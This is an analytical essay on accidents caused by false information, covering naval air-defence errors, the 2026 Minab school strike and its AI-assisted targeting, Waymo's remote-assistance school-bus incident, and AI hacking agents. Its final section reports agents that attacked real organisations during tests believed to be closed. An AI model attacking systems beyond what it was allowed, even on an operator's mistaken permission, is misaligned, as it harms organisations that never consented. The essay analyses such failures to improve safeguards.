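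These conditions also explain why the rule should not simply be extended to other machines. Patriot had to classify objects from their flight paths and a failing transponder system, and it could not coordinate manoeuvres with the aircraft. Aegis falls in between because it measured altitude accurately but, as Crowe noted, its makers had never claimed it could identify the type of aircraft it tracked. Rogers would have been right to trust the system over his crew about whether the airliner was climbing, but he could not have used it to determine whether the aircraft was an airliner or an F-14.

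### USS Gettysburg

A more recent inquiry found similar problems on USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes. In December 2024, while protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea, the ship fired on two of the carrier's jets as they returned from a mission. One missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

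Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had also broken down repeatedly. The crew still assumed both were working.

According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Houthis responded to an American attack earlier than the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, who raised his concern with his superiors. The air-defence plan had not reached all the units involved. As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed and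 labelled two of the returning jets "unknown".

That belief made the failed equipment much more dangerous. If a crew knows that friendly jets are still in the air, a missing transponder reply could easily mean a broken transponder, but if it believes they have all landed, the missing reply points to an enemy. The captain of the Vincennes had drawn a similar conclusion when an airliner did not respond.

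Corrections came too late to save the jet that was hit. At 11:25 p.m. a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered a ceasefire but did not do so for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had fired both missiles by 11:26, so a quicker order might not have saved the jet. But the cruiser had also targeted a third aircraft and could have fired again.

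U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident partly to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates keep speaking up when they think a superior is wrong. On Vincennes, one officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain only raised his hand.

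### The accidents compared

| Accident | Where the error entered | Who could have stopped it | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | A misread transponder code, then a false spoken report of a descent | The captain and the task force commander | Comparing the spoken altitude with the console |
| Patriot, 2003 | The software's classification of aircraft as missiles | The battery's crew | Reliable identification and data from other sensors |
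| Überlingen | An order from a controller who did not know what TCAS had advised | The Tupolev's crew | A clear rule on which instruction to follow |
| USS Gettysburg | The belief that all friendly jets had landed and the equipment worked | The captain and the battle watch captain | A confirmed list of aircraft still in the air |

In every case somebody had the authority to prevent the harm. At Überlingen and on Vincennes, the correct information was on an instrument in front of the people involved. Deciding in advance which source takes precedence on which fact is more useful than giving the human a veto or the machine automatic priority. A human veto would have changed nothing on Vincennes, where a human already had the final decision, and automatic priority for the machine would have made the Patriot cases worse. Aviation set rules of precedence for collision avoidance after 2002, and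 Crowe's proposal to confirm last-minute reports was a step in the same direction.

Not all of the missing safeguards were easy to provide, however. Looking at a console takes a second, but a reliable shared picture of the sky requires compatible equipment on every ship, aircraft and battery. The Defense Science Board thought the US military was a long way from having such a picture.

### Limits of accident reports

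Investigators know the outcome, so the decisive report stands out to them. In the control room of the Vincennes, it was one of many messages arriving over gunfire, while books and equipment fell from the desks during a sharp turn. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. A check that seems obvious afterwards might have been one of dozens that seemed equally sensible at the time.

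Memory is a poor substitute for recordings. Several people on Vincennes sincerely remembered a descending aircraft, and without the tapes their agreement would have looked like strong evidence. But the tapes did not preserve what Rogers and his adviser did at their own displays. The Navy removed many of the conclusions from the public version of the Gettysburg report. Military investigators may also be lenient toward their own side. Crowe, for example, assigned principal responsibility for the loss of the airliner to Iran.

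Accident reports leave out the errors people caught, so they cannot show how reliably crews correct false reports. Three accidents could result from 100 false reports of which crews corrected 97, or from four of which they corrected one. The accident files would look the same, although the first crews would be excellent and the second very poor. The files also cannot show how often a proposed safeguard would have delayed a necessary shot.

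Cases that ended safely are mostly missing from the record, but a few appear. Minutes before the airliner was hit, Vincennes challenged an Iranian patrol aircraft, which replied that it was on a search mission and would stay away. SUST, the Swiss safety investigation board, examined an incident over Switzerland in which a pilot told the controller that he was making a TCAS climb. The controller cleared him to a higher altitude, and both said they would file a report. Such reports let aviation authorities collect at least some of the errors that ended safely, but an air-defence crew that doubts a label and holds its fire may have nothing to report.

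## The 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US targeting records apparently still listed it as part of the base. The US military had at least nine years to correct the false belief behind the strike, while the captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to correct one about an airliner.

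By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its inquiry report, so most of what the public knows about the order comes from two Bloomberg investigations published in the Los Angeles Times. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) mainly covers the intelligence records. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026), which is longer, covers the planning of the attack. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from an accumulation of small decisions and missed opportunities.

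Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to nearly 200, though the sources agree much more closely on the number of children. Bloomberg's June report gives nearly 200 dead, including about 120 children, and its September report gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities put the toll at 175 or more, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* cites Iranian claims of 168 to 180 and quotes a journalist who says nobody outside the regime has confirmed them. The most detailed count comes from the prosecutor in Minab, who reported 156 dead, including 120 students, 26 teachers and 7 parents, according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*.

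### The building and its record

The table sets out the chain in order, with the kind of evidence behind each link.

| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | The building is part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US intelligence classifies the site as military | Satellite images; unnamed officials for the classification |
| 2013–2017 | Walls and new entrances separate it from the base, and it becomes a school | Satellite images, examined by several organisations |
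| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in a tool with no link to the targeting database | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
| 2019–2026 | Others review the building several times, but nobody updates the database | The same |
| February 2026 | The site enters the Maven system with its old classification and becomes a recommended first-day target | Unnamed inquiry officials |
| February 2026 | Reviewers and commanders let the target through | The same |
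| 28 February 2026 | Tomahawks hit the school | Missile fragments; unnamed inquiry officials |

There is strong evidence that the building was a school separated from the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. According to the legal analysis site Just Security, the site lost its watchtowers in those years and gained three entrances for the public, painted markings for a sports field and walls in pink and blue. The school also had a website and was active on social media. However, an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) places the school within the same walled compound as the base, so the two may still have looked like one property to anyone who did not examine the inner walls.

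Much less is certain about the analyst's remark. Bloomberg's sources describe a note about changes at the site. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. These may be two accounts of the same event, but mentioning new walls is a much weaker warning than mentioning a school.

It is also unclear whether outdated imagery explains why the later reviews left the record unchanged. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery that had not been updated for seven years, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that the old images did not show the school. But seven years before the strike was early 2019, and a commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Either the military's images were older or poorer than the commercial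 one, or they showed the changes and the people who looked at them accepted the existing label. Newer images would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

Many other news outlets repeated Bloomberg's findings, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. Some also distorted the findings. The officials Bloomberg cited listed overreliance on AI as one failure among several, but NDTV presented it as the cause, in a system that "lacks human oversight".

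The inquiry should have better evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside the responsible command would lead it, and the investigators submitted their findings in April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would appear after the midterm elections at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release, and the House version would require the Pentagon to give it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion.

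### MIDB and MARS

The analyst's remark never reached the database from which the US military develops its targets. For most purposes, that database is still the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter changes by hand. A non-public April 2026 version of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed, describes MIDB as the authoritative source on foreign installations, forces and population centres. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs".

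Its intended replacement is the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS, which will automate more of the work. The two now run side by side because the changeover is years behind schedule. At least two other systems in which analysts write remarks about images have historically had no link to the official database. The doctrine acknowledges that "no single interoperable solution has emerged".

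MIDB also holds the national no-strike lists, which name places that US forces must not attack, such as schools and religious sites. Comparing a target with those lists is a weak check when the lists and the target records come from the same database. If the only entry for the Minab building described a naval facility, the comparison would not have identified it as a school.

Outdated targeting data was a problem long before AI entered the process. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on Syria and other places where US forces had seldom fought was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts to update it by hand. In 2017, when war with North Korea seemed possible, the agencies began to update several thousand outdated targets there. Even with satellites called in to take new images, they needed more than a year to update the critical targets. The risk that a record is wrong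 grows with its age, as in the staleness formula, and updating the records for a whole country can take so long that an agency that starts when war is already likely may not finish in time.

The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both databases. It told Bloomberg that its analysts draw on all intelligence sources and work closely with military commands, but did not directly address MIDB's deficiencies or the mislabelled school.

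### Target preparation with Maven

The data went from the Defense Intelligence Agency to U.S. Central Command, or Centcom, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Officers there created the coordinates for the strike, according to the New York Times report that Human Rights Watch cites.

Centcom prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, such as satellite imagery and other surveillance, into one picture that commanders use to plan and coordinate operations. It sits between the original intelligence and the later stages of review in what the military calls the kill chain, the sequence from the first intelligence to the weapon's launch. Staff fed the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets. The site emerged as a recommended target for the first day because the Guard's navy was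 high on Centcom's list.

People then reviewed the recommendation, a process that traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. According to The New Indian Express, which summarises the Bloomberg report, confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. If the reviewers all started from the same database entry, their agreement added almost no evidence that the classification was correct.

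The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that left little time for further checks. In past conflicts, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how they served an operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes.

The saving was in compiling and ranking the list, not in finding out what a building is used for. But a longer list leaves less time to check each entry. The New Indian Express reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If this took five days of round-the-clock work, a single team would have had about seven minutes per target, and ten teams sharing the work would have had about 72. Seven minutes is too short to obtain a new satellite image, but long enough to open a public map.

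Accounts of the strike differ. Officials cited by Bloomberg and a Pentagon conclusion described in Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* refer to two Tomahawks, while the Tehran Times reports at least three missiles. A preschool teacher remembered "two simultaneous sounds", but a photo caption on Fox News puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the strikes were that far apart, someone who learned of the first could in principle have called off the second.

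### Target vetting and civilian-harm teams

Two existing procedures could have led someone to question the classification. The first is target vetting, which the doctrine calls an "optional process" that a commander may start once the target list is complete. Officials then assess whether the intelligence behind each target is accurate, looking at new imagery and any disagreement over what a site is.

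A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. According to the June report in the Los Angeles Times, Centcom vetted targets before the operations against Iran. Neither account establishes whether anyone vetted the school or, if so, which images they used.

The second procedure is a review by specialists in civilian harm. In a 2019 law, Congress told the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration expanded the work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. According to an NPR report on Michigan Public's site (2026), the specialists help compile no-strike lists, tell planners how many civilians are near a target and may suggest a smaller weapon.

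Hegseth dismantled most of these teams, cutting several by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such reviews were never mandatory, but they had become routine. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the wider programme had also lost funding for its data platform and that its senior steering committee no longer met, according to Military Times.

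It is uncertain whether the old team would have caught the error. At one hour per target, ten specialists working eight-hour days would need twelve and a half days to review 1,000 targets. Even a full team would therefore have had to choose which targets to examine, and might not have chosen a supposed naval facility. The team's advantage was that its members set out to map the civilians around a target, and anyone who did that in Minab had a good chance of finding a school.

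### Maven, its users and its data

Officials involved in the inquiry said that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for detecting flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error.

Both statements can be true. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. A person who wrongly believes that a machine checks for old records has a reason to stop checking for them. Maven may therefore have worked as Palantir designed it and still have made its users less careful. Palantir has former senior officers working at Centcom's headquarters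 to keep the software running, so it was better placed than most suppliers to notice such a misunderstanding, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did.

Other accounts blame people, including Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which also relies on unnamed sources. The history of the record supports this view. People entered the classification and reviewed the building for years without changing it, when they were under no wartime pressure. Without Maven, the same entry would have reached the same planners more slowly, which would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to consult another source. The case against Maven is therefore weaker than many headlines suggested, although it could strengthen if the inquiry shows that planners dropped an older check because they thought the software now performed it.

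Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has stressed that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when, and nothing in the public accounts contradicts him. But human authority did not protect the school, because the people who exercised it believed the record.

A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the US version of Maven as "powered in part" by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The public does not know what Claude did during the preparation for 28 February, or whether it processed the file on the Minab site. Semafor judged language models to be a long way from being able to make targeting decisions, but a model could contribute to an error without making any decision. For example, if it summarised a file and left out the date of the last photograph, a reviewer would lose an important clue. No public evidence shows whether this happened.

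### The UN finding and the US response

In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission's report, which is not binding, classed it as an indiscriminate attack. The mission also found that the missiles were aimed at the school. It said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the building was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". By this reasoning, an honest but false belief does not excuse an attacker who could have checked it and did not.

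The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what happened. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly as saying that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes. The quoted response does not address the mission's finding on verification.

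Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. The Associated Press assessment partly supports his description, since it places the school and the base in one compound. But a building in the compound was not necessarily part of the base, and the dividing wall had stood for about a decade. Critics of Iran argue that the Guard used the children as shields by keeping a school so close to its forces. If so, planners should have expected civilians there and had more reason to check which buildings were military.

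### Testing the safeguards

The most obvious repair is to link the analyst's tool to the targeting database. The 2019 remark would then have reached the database, but people might still have missed a line about new walls in a long file, and those who looked at the building later did not change its classification either. The link would have been much more effective if an unanswered remark had automatically suspended the site as a target. In Xie and colleagues' experiment on AI agents, software that detected false claims without blocking them was almost useless.

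An age warning might have stopped the order, depending on which date it used. The imagery had not been updated for seven years, so a warning for images more than two or three years old would have flagged the site. A warning based on the last review might not have, because each review would have reset the date even if it left the old classification in place. Warnings are also less effective when they are common. If, say, 400 of the 1,000 targets had old images, planners with only a few days would have been under great pressure to override the warnings and proceed.

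Checking the database against an independent source had the best chance of catching the error. The school's website, a public map or a recent commercial satellite image could have contradicted the database, and the check would have taken little enough effort to apply to every target. Journalists found this evidence easily after the strike, though they knew which building to look at. A planner with 1,000 sites would need software to make the comparison, and some of the mismatches would be false alarms.

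However, an enemy can edit public sources. If a school label on a map were enough to remove a target, armed forces would soon label their command posts as schools. A mismatch should therefore delay the strike until a person has looked at a new image, but should not by itself decide whether the strike goes ahead. The delay would usually matter little for a fixed building that has been on file for years, but more for a mobile missile launcher that may leave within the hour.

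Making vetting mandatory would help only if Centcom had skipped it for this site. If officials did vet the school, they approved it, and requiring them to vet it would have led to the same result with the same images. The rule would also need to specify the evidence, such as a recent image from outside the target file and a named person's statement of the building's current use. The school probably would not have passed as a target if Centcom had applied such a rule in Minab.

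More time alone would probably not have been enough. Centcom could have ordered new images and questioned more targets, but the years of reviews before the war suggest that people do not automatically use spare time to doubt a settled classification.

### Tools added since the strike

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and check for disqualifying facts and inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. No public figures show how many errors they miss or how many sound targets they flag, so their value is hard to judge.

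The errors that the software can find depend on the data it can read. If it has access to the analysts' remarks, it could find a conflict like the one over the Minab school. If it can read only the official database, it can find contradictions within an entry but not an entry that is consistent but wrong. Some targeting experts favour automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps, which would add information from outside the database. In June, the Pentagon introduced a similar project that uses AI agents.

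Some Centcom staff mistakenly believed that Maven checked for bad intelligence, and the new functions make that partly true. When Maven flags nothing, users are likely to assume the intelligence is sound, just as many students in the flight simulator assumed nothing was wrong when their automated aid gave no alert. Centcom could test whether its staff make this mistake by planting outdated records in training exercises.

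### DoD Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 hearing

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, does little to address an error of this kind. According to Military Times, the 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons use force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

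Maven recommends and organises targets but does not fire at them. On a plain reading, the directive does not cover such software unless it forms part of a weapon system. Extending the directive to cover it would not have saved the school. The directive tests whether people can exercise judgement, and reviewers and commanders did so over this strike. The failure in Minab was in the information they had.

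Witnesses raised the same concern in 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She wanted tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt the system.

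Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails and whether anyone can reconstruct its recommendations afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned against treating AI as the source of every problem, since it can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. A tool that compared photographs from 2012 and 2018 would have been useful in Minab.

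The commission opened the hearing with a case from Iraq in 2004. Nick Ellison, an army squad leader, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He had very little time, but he made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The reviewers at Centcom saw only a file, though they had more time than Ellison did.

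Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI played a part in an incident. This would help only with incidents the Pentagon examines. Feldstein asked how much, if at all, the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The Contrarian's *Civilian Deaths Still Shadow Precision Warfare* reports that Cooper had told senators that Centcom had one active investigation into civilian casualties after more than 13,600 strikes. That figure does not measure the error rate, because Cooper acknowledged that his command had not investigated public reports of damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities.

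## Robotaxis and AI agents given wrong information by their operators

In Minab, a false record misled the people who approved the strike. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a person misinformed a driverless car. The car had sent a question about a school bus to a remote assistant in another state, and it acted on the assistant's wrong answer.

### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo robotaxi approaching a school bus at about 7:55 a.m. The bus was picking up pupils on the other side of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

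The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the next lane. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a fourth vehicle went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The car was already on a trip and was waiting only because of the bus. The assistant never told it to go, but the false "No" had the same effect as a misinformed order to drive on.

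The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings, because the board has not yet determined the probable cause. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He explains in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the board's recommendations will not be binding.

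### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a vehicle while it drives itself. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Assistants answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car's software can use or reject the answer. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026) said that assistants generally answer "multiple-choice questions posed to them by the vehicle".

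The car's software decides when to involve a person and what to ask. The assistant is neither in the loop nor on the loop in the usual sense, because the car doesn't have to wait for approval and no assistant is watching for mistakes. Once the car acts on an answer, the assistant returns to a pool to await a request from another vehicle, so nobody had the job of watching what the car in Austin did next.

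According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), assistants can see live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and they can use a rewind function. The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe what the assistant in Novi had on screen or why they answered "No". The assistant may have looked at the lights between two flashes, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. Each problem would need a different fix, such as a longer video clip, clearer wording or a step to confirm the answer.

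Two other explanations look less likely. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) raises the questions of whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated images. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines with local licences, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres. The stop arms were still out when the car passed them, so a delay that short could not have made the bus look inactive. A frozen image could have, but there is no public evidence of one.

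### A question with two possible answers

"Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off, and the car could not tell which. If the questions had been separate and the assistant had confirmed that it was a school bus but said that its signals were off, the software could have compared the second answer with whatever its cameras showed of the lights and stop arms.

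The published prompt also doesn't show whether the assistant could answer "I can't tell". Without that option, someone with a poor view has to guess. The false "No" sent the car past a place where children were boarding, a much more serious mistake than a false "Yes", which would have kept the car waiting until the bus left. The car was in a safe state before it sent the question, and a one-word answer was enough to take it out of that state.

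A read-back would have confirmed only that the car had received "No". A response such as "The cameras show an extended stop arm. Are you sure?" would have been more useful because it would have given the assistant a reason to look again.

### Weighing the answer against the sensors

Suppose the software gives a probability p that the signals are active, and the assistant gives the wrong answer with probability e. If the assistant's errors are independent of the software's, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

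pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e))

If the software was 90% sure the signals were on (p = 0.9) and the person reporting on them is wrong 2% of the time (e = 0.02), the probability that the signals are on after that person says they are off is about 16%. If the software was 99% sure, the probability is 67%, so the signals are probably on despite the report.

The car also has to weigh the harm each mistake can do. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when the probability that the bus is active falls below about 1%. A car that started at 50% would still be at 2% after a "No", so it should keep waiting. A car that started at 90% could safely rely on the answer only if assistants were wrong less than once in about 900 answers. These inputs are illustrative, and neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published the car's estimate or the assistants' error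 rate.

So the car should have weighed the answer, and on most plausible figures it should have stayed where it was. Waymo says its cars do weigh advice. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about their remote operators, and Waymo replied that its software "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

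In the cyclist example, the car's sensors can detect the possible collision. Passing a school bus is dangerous because a child may step out from where no sensor can see. If the lane ahead is clear, a car that checks advice only for collisions would accept advice to drive on. The warehouse robot's scanner had a similar gap, since it stopped the robot only for objects that crossed its beam.

The assistant's answer also calls for caution because the assistant sees the bus through the car's own cameras. By the data-processing inequality, the video cannot contain more information about the lights than the cameras recorded. A person adds an understanding of unfamiliar situations. In Waymo's 2024 article, for example, a car sends a question about which lane an odd arrangement of traffic cones is meant to close. Telling whether a light is flashing depends much less on that kind of understanding,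 although a person may still recognise an unusual bus that the software does not.

A signal from the bus itself would be a more independent check. School Bus Fleet's site describes a HAAS Alert product that lets buses send warnings to approaching vehicles, and Koopman notes that online tracking software already shows some school buses' positions. However, a bus without the equipment would send nothing, and a car that interpreted a missing signal as "no bus" would repeat the omission errors seen in the flight-simulator studies.

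### Software faults

The assistant's answer does not explain the other school bus incidents, many of which happened earlier. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because of a different fault, which could occur without anyone giving a wrong answer. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's filing, which describes software features meant to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus and start it moving again.

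Waymo said it had fixed the problem by 17 November. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the Austin school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December and said the latest came after the fix. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were getting on and off buses, and said the company refused.

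| Date | Event | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, opens an evaluation | Software |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo notifies NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | Software |
| 12 January 2026 | An assistant answers "No" and the car passes the bus | A person's answer and the car's use of it |
| 14 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus on a special-needs route | Not established |
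| 25 March 2026 | A Waymo car passes another Austin bus | Not established |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles | Not established; the query will look for causes |

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB has added the March incident to its investigation. Waymo responded that it cares deeply about safety and would keep working with the district and the board.

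*NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) covers the recall query, a check on whether an earlier recall solved the problem. NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished its software fix (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

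That reply is encouraging, but citations don't capture every violation. The period includes the summer holidays, and Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras that record violations, whereas Atlanta depends on witnesses. NHTSA will also need to separate the incidents by cause. A software update that stops cars from setting off on their own would not necessarily make them reject a false answer from an assistant, and retraining assistants would not help when a car never contacts one.

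Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars' violation record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of violations, but they also make up the vast majority of traffic. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times it met a stopped bus, but neither Peña's statement nor Koopman's article gives those figures.

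### The Senate inquiry

Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to say how often remote operators help their cars. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the false answer in Austin was one error in a thousand answers or one in a million. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how its cars perform, because the software resolves most questions before a person answers. Even if so, the number of answers that reach a car and the share that are wrong would be highly relevant.

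The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's report cites the Austin incident to cast doubt on these assurances. The incident shows that Waymo's safeguard can fail, but it is not evidence about the other six companies' systems.

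Markey had asked each company to describe any crash or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. Interiano (2026), responding for the truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, said only that its specialists give advice and do not operate the vehicle. This leaves open whether any such event had occurred. It also implies that advice cannot cause a crash because the software makes the final decision. But a specialist's false answer can be harmful because the software uses it to decide.

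At a Senate hearing in February, Peña described an assistant's guidance as "just one additional input". Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that one additional input can be enough to make someone a driver. He suggests that the car could count as operating at a lower level of automation, with a human supervising the driving, for the few tens of seconds when it asks for help. This would clarify who is responsible, but an assistant who sees the scene for a few seconds and cannot brake is poorly placed to take on a driver's duties.

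On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. The most useful result would be a record of each question sent to a remote assistant, the answer, the software's estimate before the answer arrived, and what the car did next. Investigators could then count the wrong answers that the software rejected as well as those it followed, which they cannot do from accident files alone. Aurora already records its specialists' sessions, and Tesla told Markey that it audits a selection of sessions every week.

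### AI agents in tests that were not closed

In Austin, the false information came in reply to a question. An AI agent can also receive false information in its instructions, before it starts work. Anthropic, Meta and Google have described agents that reached real organisations in 2026 during what their operators believed were closed tests.

A closed test of an agent's hacking ability uses imitation targets on a network with no outside connection, so the operator can safely let the agent attack whatever it finds. If someone has left a connection open, that permission is a misinformed order, because it rests on the operator's false belief that the network is closed. An agent that attacks outside systems may then be doing exactly what its operator asked.

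An agent may see evidence that a target is real before its operator does, but the evidence can be hard to interpret because designers make imitation targets look realistic. Suppose one test in 1,000 has an open route, and a particular sign of a real organisation appears in every open test and in one in five closed tests. When an agent sees the sign, the chance that the test is open is only about 0.5%. If designers let the sign appear in only one closed test in 10,000, the chance would be about 91%, and the agent would have a strong reason to stop.

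An agent that accepts the statement "everything you can reach is simulated" as certain during a test will not question it later. A better instruction would say that the targets are expected to be simulated and that the agent must stop if it finds signs that one is not. An unnecessary stop wastes one test run, but continuing against a real target could damage an organisation that never agreed to take part.

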